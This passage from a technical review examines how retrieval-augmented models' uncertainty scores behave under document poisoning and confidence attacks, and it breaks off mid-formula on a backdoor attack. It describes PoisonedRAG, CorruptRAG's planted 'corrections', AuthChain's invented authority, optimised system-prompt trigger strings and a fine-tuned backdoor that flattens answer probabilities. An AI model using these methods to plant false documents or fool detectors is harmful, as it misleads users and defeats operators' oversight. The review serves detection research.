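*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of models to find out why entropy separates good and bad answers so poorly in retrieval systems. It studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the token the model is about to write. Some heads, called induction heads, copy sequences. If a passage contains "Lalo Schifrin" and the model has just written "Lalo", an induction head attends to the token that followed "Lalo" in the passage and makes "Schifrin" more probable. To find such heads, researchers give the model a random sequence twice and measure how strongly each head, during the repeat, attends to the token that came next the first time.

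Induction heads also seem to activate entropy neurons, units in the model's last layer that flatten its probabilities. These neurons have large output weights but shift all the logits by almost the same amount, so they have little direct effect on which token is most probable. They flatten the probabilities through a normalisation step that divides the model's activations by their overall size. When the entropy neurons activate strongly, the divisor grows and the differences between the logits shrink. In the earlier example, logits of 12 and 8 gave the first token a probability of 0.982, for an entropy of 0.09. Halving the logits to 6 and 4 lowers the probability to 0.881 and raises the entropy to 0.37.

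*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) had already linked induction heads to entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model. Intervening on induction heads significantly affected five of the six entropy neurons tested. Those experiments used repeated sequences of tokens, so they do not show whether the link also holds when a model answers from documents.

Kuleshova and colleagues tested this by ablation, replacing a component's output with its average over a reference dataset. They used questions from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about text passages, and also ablated randomly chosen components for comparison.

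- They ablated the five strongest induction heads on correct answers where those heads were most active. The probability of the right answer fell, and the entropy rose more than it did with random heads.
- The same ablation reduced the activity of the entropy neurons in all three models tested. Ablating random heads changed it very little.
- They ablated the entropy neurons themselves, and the entropy fell. Ablating random neurons had almost no effect.

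Copying therefore both raises and lowers entropy, but the first experiment shows that it lowers entropy overall. This fits the average fall that Soudani and colleagues measured. The entropy neurons cancel only part of the reduction, so a copied answer can be less uncertain than it would be without copying and still score high enough to cause a false alarm.

Copying is an incomplete explanation for the fall in uncertainty. Kuleshova and colleagues didn't compare the same questions with and without documents, so their experiments don't establish that copying causes the fall. Copying also can't explain why uncertainty falls with a random passage, which normally contains no answer to copy. Refusals or the shorter answer format are more plausible explanations in that case.

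### Correcting entropy for copying

The INTRYGUE score multiplies an answer's entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are:

INTRYGUE = (combined sink rate of the induction heads) × (combined entropy of the answer's tokens)

The method computes the entropy at each token from the model's full next-token distribution, so it needs no repeated samples. The sink rate measures how strongly an attention head concentrates on a single token, often a punctuation mark, while the model writes its answer. A high rate indicates that the head isn't copying. If two answers both have an entropy of 0.6, but the first has a sink rate of 0.2 and the second has a sink rate of 0.8, the first scores 0.12 and the second scores 0.48.

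Kuleshova and colleagues tested the INTRYGUE score on question answering and summarisation with six open models of 4 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Its largest relative gain over the best competing method was 7.8%, for Mistral-7B's summaries of news articles, where INTRYGUE had an AUROC of 0.69 and the competitor 0.64. On Mistral-7B's long answers to web questions from MS MARCO, INTRYGUE reached 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the strongest competitor, a score based on token probability, and 0.67 for the highest token entropy alone.

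The gains were small on CoQA, where the median answer was two to five words long. INTRYGUE scored 0.80 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.79 for average token entropy, and did slightly worse for Mistral-7B, at 0.82 compared with 0.83. Results typically varied by several hundredths between runs, so differences this small mean little. The correction did harm on yes-or-no answers, which a model often can't copy from the passage, raising Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate from 31% to 43%.

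The idea that copying leads to false alarms has better support. When the highest token entropy in one of Qwen3-8B's CoQA answers signalled a hallucination but the induction heads were active, the alarm was correct only 8.1% of the time. Hallucinations made up 14.6% of all the model's answers in this test, so random alarms would have been correct more often.

INTRYGUE measures how faithful an answer is to the retrieved text. Kuleshova and colleagues warn that if the retriever returns false text and the model copies it, the uncertainty score will be low.

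### Missing knowledge and errors against the text

Retrieval can also change the mix of errors. A system that fetches missing facts should make fewer mistakes from ignorance, so a larger share of its mistakes may involve text in its prompt. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested how well detectors find these two types of error. They call an error extrinsic if the model invents or misremembers a fact that it should either know from training or admit it doesn't know, and intrinsic if the answer contradicts the given text or goes beyond it.

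Hajji and colleagues used six open models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For extrinsic errors, they asked questions based on Wikipedia articles the models weren't given and questions about things that don't exist. For intrinsic errors, they gave the models passages that lacked the answer, contradicted themselves or contradicted real-world facts. The consistency-based detectors sampled ten answers to each question.

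Semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic errors, since a model that lacks a fact tends to invent a different answer each time. It did poorly on intrinsic errors. On passages that contradicted themselves, its AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.469, slightly worse than guessing, and perplexity's was 0.504. Hajji and colleagues infer that the model gives similar answers on every try when the passage is contradictory. A score that combined token probabilities with the attention the model paid to its input reached 0.722.

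The comparison somewhat favours the attention score, because Hajji and colleagues tuned one of its settings to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks, but that doesn't explain semantic entropy's result of 0.469. When they pooled all their question sets, semantic entropy nearly matched the best attention score for Qwen-2.5-7B, with an AUROC of 0.772 against 0.795. The pooled figure includes many questions without documents, so it may be too optimistic for a retrieval system whose errors are mostly intrinsic.

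Intrinsic errors can also be true statements. When a passage contradicts the facts, Hajji and colleagues expect the model to follow the passage, so a model that gives the true answer from memory counts as hallucinating. A detector that does well on those questions is therefore measuring faithfulness to the passage.

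## What misleading and poisoned documents do to uncertainty scores

A planted document can lower a model's uncertainty the same way a legitimate one does, by putting an answer in the prompt. But if the planted document contradicts the other documents or what the model learned in training, uncertainty can rise. The outcome depends on how much probability the model gives the planted answer.

### How a successful attack limits entropy

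Suppose a poisoned system gives the target answer with probability 1 − e and divides the remaining e among K − 1 other answers. Its semantic entropy can then be at most

H(e) + e × ln(K − 1)

Here H(e) = −e × ln e − (1 − e) × ln(1 − e) is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty about whether a sample gives the target answer. The second term adds the uncertainty about which other answer appears, weighted by e, the fraction of samples that miss the target. For a given e, this term is largest when the other answers are equally likely.

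For e = 0.05 and K = 10, the limit is 0.199 + 0.110 = 0.31 nats. The score in the earlier example without documents was 0.898, so an attacker who gets "John Williams" into 95% of the samples cuts the score by about two-thirds or more. With 100 possible answers instead of 10, the limit rises only to 0.43.

The limit applies to the model's actual probabilities, which a detector has to estimate from samples. With ten samples, all ten are "John Williams" about 60% of the time, and the estimated entropy is 0. Another 32% of the time, one sample differs and the estimate is 0.33. An estimate as high as 0.898 requires at least three answers other than "John Williams", which happens about 1% of the time.

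Other consistency scores react differently to a stray answer:

| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | Averaged over clusters | Degree | Sum of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Williams | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 Williams, 1 Schifrin | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 5 Williams, 5 Schifrin | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 6 Schifrin, 3 Williams, 1 Mancini | 0.90 | 1.34 | 0.54 | 3 |

The averaged estimator, here with rescaled cluster probabilities, gives a higher uncertainty score when nearly all the samples give the attacker's target answer than when they split evenly, because one stray answer counts as much as nine copies of the target. The limit above doesn't hold for this estimator, so an attack reliably keeps the score low only when all the samples agree.

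### When the attack only half succeeds

If the system gives only two different answers, the entropy is 0.69 at an even split, 0.33 at 90:10 and 0.10 at 98:2. It is the same whichever answer is in the majority, so a score of 0.33 can mean that either the true answer or the false one appears nine times in ten.

Whether an attack raises the uncertainty score also depends on how sure the model was before the attack. The next table compares the unsure model from the earlier example with one that gives the correct composer, Schifrin, a probability of 98% and Williams 2%. Planted text raises the probability of Williams to 50% or 95%, and the other answers keep their relative proportions.

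| | Before the attack | Williams at 50% | Williams at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the answer | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Unsure model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

A half-successful attack raises the entropy sevenfold in the model that starts out confident in the correct answer, which would probably trigger a detector, but leaves it unchanged in the model that starts out unsure. A nearly complete attack gives a low score in both models, although the first model's entropy is still slightly higher than it was before the attack.

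Published attack success rates don't show where on this scale an attack falls, because they are averages over questions. A rate of 90% could mean that every question yields the target answer in 90% of samples, which gives each question an entropy of 0.33. It could also mean that 90% of the questions always yield the target answer and the rest never do, and the entropy could then be 0 for all of them. Distinguishing these cases requires sampling each question repeatedly.

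### Experiments in which models became more certain

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, give an example of false confidence. They asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. Without any context, it answered "Joe Biden". After reading a made-up sentence about an "Oliver Trump" winning the 2024 election, it answered "Oliver Trump", with a higher logit than "Joe Biden" had received.

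For the full experiment, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the supporting passages for 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions to include plausible falsehoods. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9b, a model built mainly for Arabic, each answered the questions with no passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading rewrite. The researchers drew 15 answers per question in each condition and used GPT-4.1-mini to mark them.

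With misleading passages, the models were often wrong in almost all 15 samples. Zhou and colleagues then selected the questions where a model was right in more than 60% of samples without a passage and in fewer than 40% with the misleading one. On these questions, the uncertainty scores contracted towards the low end. The researchers had expected them to rise, since the passage contradicted the answer the model usually gave without it. The shift was strongest for Gemma3-12B and clear for Qwen2.5-7B. For Fanar1-9b, the average moved little, but the scores bunched more tightly.

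Their uncertainty score is neither semantic entropy nor perplexity. For each token it uses the K highest logits, a_1 to a_K:

token uncertainty = K / Σ (a_k + 1)

The researchers then averaged the ten lowest token scores in the answer, so the result describes the parts the model was surest of. The score also depends on the overall level of the logits. With K = 2, the earlier logit pairs (12, 8) and (22, 18) score 0.091 and 0.048, although their entropy is the same. The contraction may therefore reflect higher logits, and an entropy score might not have fallen by a similar amount.

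The experimental design may also have encouraged confident errors. The researchers told the models to answer only from the sources provided, so a model that repeated the false passage was following instructions. They also selected questions where the answer had changed in most samples, which excluded cases where the passage produced an even split and entropy should be highest. gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI tested later, was a partial exception, as its uncertainty on Natural Questions stayed fairly stable when misleading passages made it wrong.

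Ren and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with documents made by PoisonedRAG, an actual poisoning attack. They took the training questions from 2Wiki, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and replaced two of the five passages retrieved for each question with the poisoned documents. They measured the average probability of the answer's tokens and how similar ten sampled answers were.

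Poisoned answers had a higher average token probability than clean ones, and that probability varied less. The ten samples also resembled one another more closely. This is the most direct evidence that a standard attack can create false confidence in both a token-probability score and a consistency score. The researchers attribute this to attackers optimising planted text to make the target answer likely. But PoisonedRAG is designed only to make the model give that answer, so the false confidence seems to be a by-product. Attacks that optimise the confidence score itself may raise confidence further.

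The comparison is between clean and poisoned answers, not between correct and incorrect ones. Questions that require several facts are hard for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the five clean passages may not contain all the facts needed. Many clean answers may therefore have been uncertain or wrong, while the planted texts supplied a complete answer. A fairer baseline for a hallucination detector would include only the clean answers that were correct.

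Ren and colleagues conclude that false confidence makes uncertainty-based detection ineffective, but they report no AUROC for perplexity or agreement between samples. They show the differences in these scores only in a chart. Their results table omits both scores and compares their own detector, which uses the model's attention, with three other trained or internal-state detectors and several language models asked to spot poisoning directly. A difference in average scores can correspond to an AUROC only slightly below 0.5 or one close to 0, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

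### Evidence that poisoning raises uncertainty

*Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion with a similar model and the same attack. The experiment used Llama-3.1 8B, 100 HotpotQA questions and planted texts from PoisonedRAG. For each question, Levi assembled up to ten sets of five clean passages and computed TokenSAR, the relevance-weighted token-probability score, for the model's output on each set. Levi used these scores as the normal range, then replaced one, two or three of the clean passages with planted ones and checked whether the new score was an outlier.

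TokenSAR flagged 2,010 of 2,496 poisoned sets, or about 81%. It worked equally well when the model summarised the documents instead of answering the question, so an operator could screen documents without knowing which question an attacker had chosen. Levi attributes the result to higher uncertainty in the model's output.

The test can't support that explanation, because it flags both unusually low and unusually high scores, and Levi doesn't report how many of each it flagged. If most of the flagged scores were low, the result would agree with Ren and colleagues. The count also includes every poisoned set, whether or not the attack changed the answer.

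Levi did not measure a false-alarm rate either, and acknowledges that doing so needs more clean samples. The omission matters because the clean sets for a question shared many passages, so their scores may have varied little. A new honest passage might then have looked like an outlier too.

The printed formula for the outlier limit also appears to contain an error. It includes the square root of t² / (N − t²), where N is the number of clean sets and t comes from a standard statistical table. At N = 10 and the study's significance level, t² is about 11.3, so the denominator is negative and the limit is not a real number. The usual version, Grubbs's test, has N − 2 + t² in the denominator and gives a limit of 2.18 standard deviations. That limit would flag roughly 7% of clean outputs if the scores followed a normal distribution.

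Levi's software may have used the correct formula, but the counts are also odd. TokenSAR flagged the same number of sets, 2,010, with the summary prompt as with the question prompt, although the two tasks produce very different text. Until someone repeats the experiment with clean controls, the 81% is weak evidence about TokenSAR and almost no evidence about whether poisoning raises or lowers its scores.

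An older experiment gives better evidence that false text can raise uncertainty. In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B on TriviaQA. They kept only the questions each model had answered correctly, then put a false statement before each question, such as the claim that Alfred Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They measured perplexity, average token probability and the entropy over the ten most likely tokens at each position.

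When the false statement appeared once and the model answered wrongly, uncertainty rose by up to 56.6%. The researchers then repeated the statement two, five and ten times, and all four models became steadily more certain of their wrong answers. In the most extreme case, uncertainty was 52.8% lower than without the false statement. Uncertainty about the answers that stayed correct levelled off. The difference in uncertainty between wrong and correct answers, which some detectors rely on, would therefore have shrunk with each increase in repetition.

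The repetitions also reduced accuracy:

| Answers still correct | No false statement | Once | Twice | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 92.1% | 75.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2% | 78.1% | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 51.6% | 35.2% | 26.5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 82.9% | 35.9% | 23.1% | 15.8% |

Three models score below 100% in the first column because they sometimes changed a correct answer when asked again. When the prompt stressed that the answer should be true, GPT-4o still got 81.0% right after ten repetitions.

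Fastowski and Kasneci conclude that high uncertainty may reveal a single false statement but is unsuitable for detecting attacks in general. The statements they tested were single sentences with no accurate document beside them, and the models are now old. Still, this is the clearest case of uncertainty both rising and falling within one experiment.

### What decides the direction

The experiments are consistent with entropy rising while the target answer competes with another answer and falling once the target dominates. None of them tracked the target answer's share of the samples as the planted evidence grew stronger, so this pattern is an inference.

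The number of planted documents may affect how uncertain the model appears. If PoisonedRAG's success rates for one, two and four planted texts (48%, 76% and 90%) applied equally to every question and only two answers competed, the entropy would be 0.69, 0.55 and 0.33. Under those assumptions, a second planted text would change more answers and also make the changed answers look more certain. This fits Fastowski and Kasneci's finding that uncertainty fell when statements were repeated, although ten copies of a sentence are easier to spot than several differently worded documents.

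Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, varied the number of misleading passages more directly. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 TruthfulQA questions using three passages, of which zero to three were misleading. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without passages:

| Misleading passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
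|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Adding retrieved passages caused most of the errors, whether or not one was misleading. GPT-4o had answered 74 questions correctly. The percentages correspond to 28 wrong answers on these questions with three non-misleading passages, and 31 when one of the three was misleading. Yigit-Sert selected the non-misleading passages automatically, and some probably didn't state the answer.

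The misleading passages had a much larger effect on how assertive the wrong answers sounded. Yigit-Sert graded the wording of every wrong answer as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2). Compared with wrong answers based on honest passages, GPT-4o's average grade was 1.17 points higher with one misleading passage and two honest ones, and 1.61 points higher with three misleading passages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the differences were 0.87 and 1.59. However, wording is only a rough guide to a model's token probabilities, and the models may have copied the tone of the misleading passages, which were written to sound confident.

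When a poisoned document contradicts clean documents and the model's own knowledge, uncertainty should rise unless the attacker's target answer prevails. Attackers can try to resolve the conflict in their favor by phrasing the false text as a correction, as Zhang and colleagues do in CorruptRAG. Unlike an ordinary false passage, a correction gives the model a reason to reject the competing claim.

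With one planted text among five, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84–98% of questions across three question sets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. The researchers also tested a defence that adds more texts with the correct answer. It was far less effective against CorruptRAG, whose planted text discredits those texts in advance, than against PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, the defence cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but the rates for CorruptRAG's two versions fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%.

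AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), relies on invented authority. Its planted document covers every part of the question in one connected argument, then adds a respected institution's endorsement and a recent date. Averaged across six models, including GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-V3, the attack succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions items with only one planted document among the top five.

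The researchers tested the authority signals separately on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. They changed the correct answer in genuine documents to a false one, with or without invented authority, and mixed these with honest documents. These are the success rates:

| Share of honest documents | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-3.5, authority | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, authority | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, authority |
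|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.6% | 71.7% | 41.1% | 55.4% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 67% | 14.5% | 52.1% | 16.2% | 40.2% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| 75% | 7.6% | 47.0% | 16.8% | 42.9% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

Plain false documents rarely misled GPT-4o when it knew the answer and most of the documents supported that answer. Adding invented authority to the false documents raised their success rate from 2.5% to 46.1% in the hardest setting.

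Neither attack paper measured uncertainty, and the 46.1% rate is consistent with either high or low entropy. If GPT-4o gave the target answer in about 46% of its samples on every question, the entropy would be 0.69, close to the maximum for two answers, and the attack would be easy to notice. If the authority signals worked in every sample on 46% of the questions and in none on the others, the entropy would be near 0 throughout. A document that gives the model a reason to choose one answer seems more likely to produce the second result, but this needs testing. CorruptRAG's rates are less ambiguous, because even if a question yields the target answer in only 97% of samples, the entropy with two competing answers is only about 0.13.

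These factors may explain why the findings conflict. Zhou and colleagues looked only at questions where most sampled answers followed the misleading passage, so we would expect low uncertainty. Ren and colleagues planted two texts on questions that their model probably couldn't answer alone. Fastowski and Kasneci used questions the models could answer, so a single false statement contradicted what the models already knew. In Levi's poisoned sets, between one and three of every five texts were planted, so uncertainty may have risen in some cases and fallen in others.

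### Whether wrong answers still get higher scores

An attack can defeat a detector by mixing up how right and wrong answers rank by uncertainty, even if average uncertainty doesn't fall. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) shows this for stated confidence. It tested a system that answers questions about construction rules, built on LightRAG, which organises documents as a graph. The model answered questions using a clean and a poisoned version of the collection, and rated its confidence in each answer, with 5 as the top rating.

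| | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated 5 | 95% | 75% |
| Strictly correct among answers rated 5 | 91.4% | 61.6% |
| AUROC of the rating | 0.650 | 0.489 |

The model became less confident under attack and gave fewer top ratings. But its ratings no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC fell by 0.161 (interval 0.043 to 0.285). If a system warned users about every answer rated below 5, the share of all answers that were both not strictly correct and shown without a warning would rise from about 8% to about 29% under the attack.

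Stated confidence was already a weak signal on the clean collection, so the result doesn't show how a stronger score would do. No published table seems to compare token probability, semantic entropy and graph measures by AUROC on the same poisoned answers. Zhou and colleagues report AUROCs for average log-probability of 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, but those tests, which were used to evaluate probes, had no misleading passages and so can't show what poisoning does to an uncertainty score. The claim that poisoning defeats uncertainty-based detectors therefore rests on the entropy argument, shifts in averages and this one result for stated confidence.

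### Very low uncertainty as an alarm

If poisoned answers are unusually certain, a detector could treat very low uncertainty as suspicious. Ren and colleagues' averages suggest that this would work better than chance in their experiment. But a true answer that is well supported by the documents should also have very low uncertainty. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, correct passages lowered uncertainty too, and for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B, the scores of the newly corrected answers clustered tightly at the low end.

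Suppose a system receives 10,000 questions, of which 100 are under attack, and that 90% of the poisoned answers and 40% of the honest ones fall below the low threshold that triggers an alarm. The alarm would catch 90 poisoned answers but also flag 3,960 honest ones, so only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. With the construction system's ratings, an alarm on every top rating would do worse than random flagging, because it would flag 75% of the answers from the poisoned collection and 95% of those from the clean one.

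Semantic entropy also can't distinguish true from false answers when all the sampled answers agree in meaning, because it is zero in both cases. Token probabilities and logits can still differ between poisoned answers and well-supported true ones, but the features that make planted text convincing can also make honest text convincing. In AuthChain tests where half of the documents were false, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1% when the honest documents were rewritten in the same connected form as the planted ones. A detector that treated strong, complete support as a warning would penalise the best documents in the collection.

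Comparing each question's score with its own past scores might work better than a single low threshold. Levi's method does this, but it needs several document sets per question that are already known to be clean, and an operator who had those could answer the question from them. Flagging a large fall in uncertainty when retrieval is switched on is simpler, but judging by Soudani and colleagues' PopQA results for Llama2, it would mostly flag helpful documents. In those results, semantic entropy fell far more when retrieval corrected a wrong answer than when it made a right answer wrong.

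An operator could also watch for a new document that changes the model's answer and produces a low uncertainty score. This would catch a planted correction of the kind CorruptRAG uses, but it would also flag a genuine news report that a country had left OPEC, which should have the same effects.

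## Attacks aimed at the confidence score itself

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG are answer attacks, which try to change the model's answer and affect the uncertainty score only as a by-product. A score attack tries to change the score without changing the answer.

### The objectives of a score attack

Let a(x) be the model's answer to prompt x, U(x) its uncertainty score, and x_d the prompt after the attacker has made a change d. An answer attack needs only a(x_d) = target answer, so U doesn't appear in its objective. A score attack has one of these objectives:

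False confidence: minimise U(x_d), subject to a(x_d) = a(x), where a(x) is wrong

False doubt: maximise U(x_d), subject to a(x_d) = a(x), where a(x) is right

The change d must also be one the attacker can make, such as planting a single document or rewording the question without changing its meaning. If the attacker controls the model's weights, d includes changes to the model as well as the prompt.

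An attacker can raise the entropy a lot without changing the model's answer. Suppose a model chooses among six options and gives one a probability of 0.95 and the others 0.01 each, for an entropy of 0.28. If an attack changes these probabilities to 0.20 and 0.16, the same option still comes first, but the entropy rises to 1.79, almost the maximum for six options. Having to keep the answer restricts the attacker more when the system samples its answer at random, because after this attack it would give the original answer only one time in five.

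*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a confidence estimate should stay the same when someone rewords the prompt or the answer without changing its meaning. Methods that fail this requirement are open to attacks on the score. Chen, Tang and Chen report in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs* that confidence can vary a lot with the phrasing of a prompt while the prediction stays the same. They use this variation to guide attacks on the answer, so a confidence score that outsiders can read may help attackers find attacks that work.

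The access an attacker needs differs widely:

| Access | Who might have it | Score attacks tested so far |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A user, or someone who tampers with the operator's instructions | Both directions |
| Model weights | Someone who publishes a modified model for others to download | False doubt |
| Retrieved document | Anyone who can add text to the collection | None found in a limited search |

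Users have little reason to mislead a detector about their own questions. The more serious prompt-level threat is a change to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, because it affects every user.

### An instruction to sound confident

Bakman and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They added an instruction to sound confident, then measured how well each of 19 uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Three of the scores require the model's internal states, so they could be computed only for Llama-3-8B. The models answered without retrieved documents.

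For Llama-3-8B, the researchers used a short, fixed instruction to answer directly and without hesitation. For GPT-4o-mini, they searched for a more damaging version by having a language model rewrite the instruction over 15 rounds and measuring how much each version harmed three of the uncertainty scores on 150 TriviaQA training questions. The most damaging version told GPT-4o-mini to sound certain whether or not its answer was accurate.

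They graded the scores by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, an evaluator rejects answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and records what share of the remaining answers is correct. The average of that share is the area A under a curve. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the formula:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

Here A_random comes from rejecting answers at random and A_perfect from rejecting all the wrong answers first. A PRR of 1 means the score ranks answers perfectly, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it does worse.

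The seven answers used earlier to explain AUROC, four correct and three wrong, give A_score = 0.827, A_random = 0.571 and A_perfect = 0.863, so the PRR is 0.88. Adding the poisoned answer with its score of 0.05 changes these three areas to 0.532, 0.5 and 0.817. The PRR falls to 0.10, whereas the AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.69. The PRR falls further because the poisoned answer has the lowest uncertainty and so stays in the set until the end, which makes PRR a severe test of a detector that faces confident errors.

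Without the added instruction, the best score for each model had a PRR of 0.78 (Llama-3-8B) and 0.77 (GPT-4o-mini) on TriviaQA, and 0.72 and 0.69 on GSM8K. The instruction lowered performance, most for probability-based scores on GPT-4o-mini and less for consistency-based scores. Bakman and colleagues show these losses only in charts. Typos and earlier chat messages did little harm to most scores, so changing the prompt does not by itself explain the losses.

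Bakman and colleagues classify semantic entropy as probability-based because their version uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. Their consistency-based group consists of the graph measures and a method that rewords the question and compares the replies. The finding that consistency-based scores held up better therefore doesn't cover semantic entropy, even though that score also depends on agreement between samples.

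The two models' results also can't be compared directly, because only GPT-4o-mini was tested with an instruction chosen by searching for one that damaged the confidence scores. Two of the three scores used in that search, eccentricity and kernel language entropy, were graph measures, which makes the resilience of the graph measures somewhat more convincing. However, the search may have favoured instructions that mainly hurt the third score, mean log-probability.

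The researchers allowed the answers to change, so this was not a pure score attack. PRR measures only how well a score ranks the answers. A lower PRR shows that the model's uncertainty had become a worse guide to which answers were wrong, which doesn't necessarily mean the model became more certain overall.

### Why the ranking may not hold for poisoned documents

An instruction to sound confident doesn't tell the model which answer to give. The unsure model in the earlier example might write "It was undoubtedly" before each name, but if its samples still split 6, 3 and 1, the degree score remains 0.54. The mean log-probability does change, because predictable extra words, like any padding, mask the model's uncertainty about the name. This difference would explain why measures of agreement did better, but Bakman and colleagues didn't test that.

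A planted falsehood changes the part of the answer that the graph measures compare. If every sample repeats the planted name, the graph measures fall to their minimum, and the entropy bound keeps semantic entropy low too. Token probabilities can still vary between unanimous answers, so they could even be the better signal. In Ren and colleagues' test, PoisonedRAG made both kinds of score look more confident, which gives no reason to expect consistency-based scores to be more robust.

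One document might have both effects, as Yigit-Sert's confidently worded passages may have. A fair comparison would therefore need to vary a planted text's tone separately from its claim.

### Attacks that lower stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, worked in the opposite direction. Their attacks make a model report less confidence, so they create false doubt. If C(q) is the confidence the model states for question q, the attack looks for a reworded question q′ as follows:

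minimise C(q′), subject to similarity(q, q′) > τ

The threshold τ is meant to preserve the question's meaning, but the objective does not require the answer to stay the same, and in practice the answer often changed.

The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on 200 questions from each of three sets: medical exam questions, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 under four kinds of prompt. Some attacks measure how much each word contributes to the stated confidence and then replace the most influential words with synonyms. Others try random changes and keep the ones that work. The table gives averages over both models, all the question sets and all the prompts:

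| Change to the question | Average fall in confidence | Questions where confidence fell | Average fall on those questions | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for influential words | 5.8 points | 29.3% | 18.5 points | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Random substitutions, swaps and deletions | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% | 74.0% |

The average fall is small because most questions were unaffected, but a fall of 18 points would lower the confidence in a correct answer from 90 to 72. A system that sends every answer below 80 to a human reviewer would flag it. Models that gave a separate confidence for each step of their reasoning were less confident to begin with and easier to attack. Newer and larger models were also vulnerable. The same random changes lowered GPT-4o's confidence by an average of 4.8 points.

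Some of the answer changes may not be model errors, because deleting or swapping words can change a question's meaning even when a similarity measure rates the two versions as close.

The paper's claim that attacks changed up to 100% of correct answers also rests partly on a very small number of answers. Its percentages work out to 126 correct answers on 200 TruthfulQA questions when Llama-3-8B was asked to answer directly, but only 7 when it was asked to reason first. Random typos then changed all seven. The drop from 126 to 7 suggests a fault in how the researchers extracted or marked the answers.

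Strings of trigger words added to the system prompt caused the largest falls in confidence, lowering the average by up to about 30 points. Obadinma and Zhu began with random strings drawn from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty. They kept the strings that lowered confidence most, recombined them and repeated the process. The method uses only the model's replies, and one string can affect many questions.

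In that most extreme case, where Llama-3-8B reasoned before answering, the optimised words lowered confidence by 29.5 points and random words by only 1.3. But random words changed about as many of the wrong answers (71%) as the optimised words did (68%). The optimisation therefore explains the loss of confidence but not the changed answers, since any stray text in the system prompt would probably have changed many of them.

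Obadinma and Zhu also tested existing attacks that target accuracy alone. On a sentiment test, these attacks reduced accuracy but lowered stated confidence by at most 5%. A useful confidence score should fall when the model makes more mistakes, so this small drop, which the researchers describe as robustness, is closer to the false confidence that a poisoned document can cause.

Most of the defences the researchers tried were ineffective or made the problem worse. None of the attacks used retrieved documents, so the results show that stated confidence is easy to disturb through the prompt, but not how much a planted passage would change it.

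### A backdoor that flattens the probabilities

An earlier attack was designed more deliberately to preserve the model's answer, but it required control of the model's weights. In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the attacker fine-tunes a model to add a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger in the prompt. The model behaves normally unless the trigger is present. The trigger makes the model's probabilities almost equal across the options of a multiple-choice question but keeps its original choice slightly ahead.

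The training loss has two parts:

loss = λ × KL(uniform ‖ P) + cross-entropy

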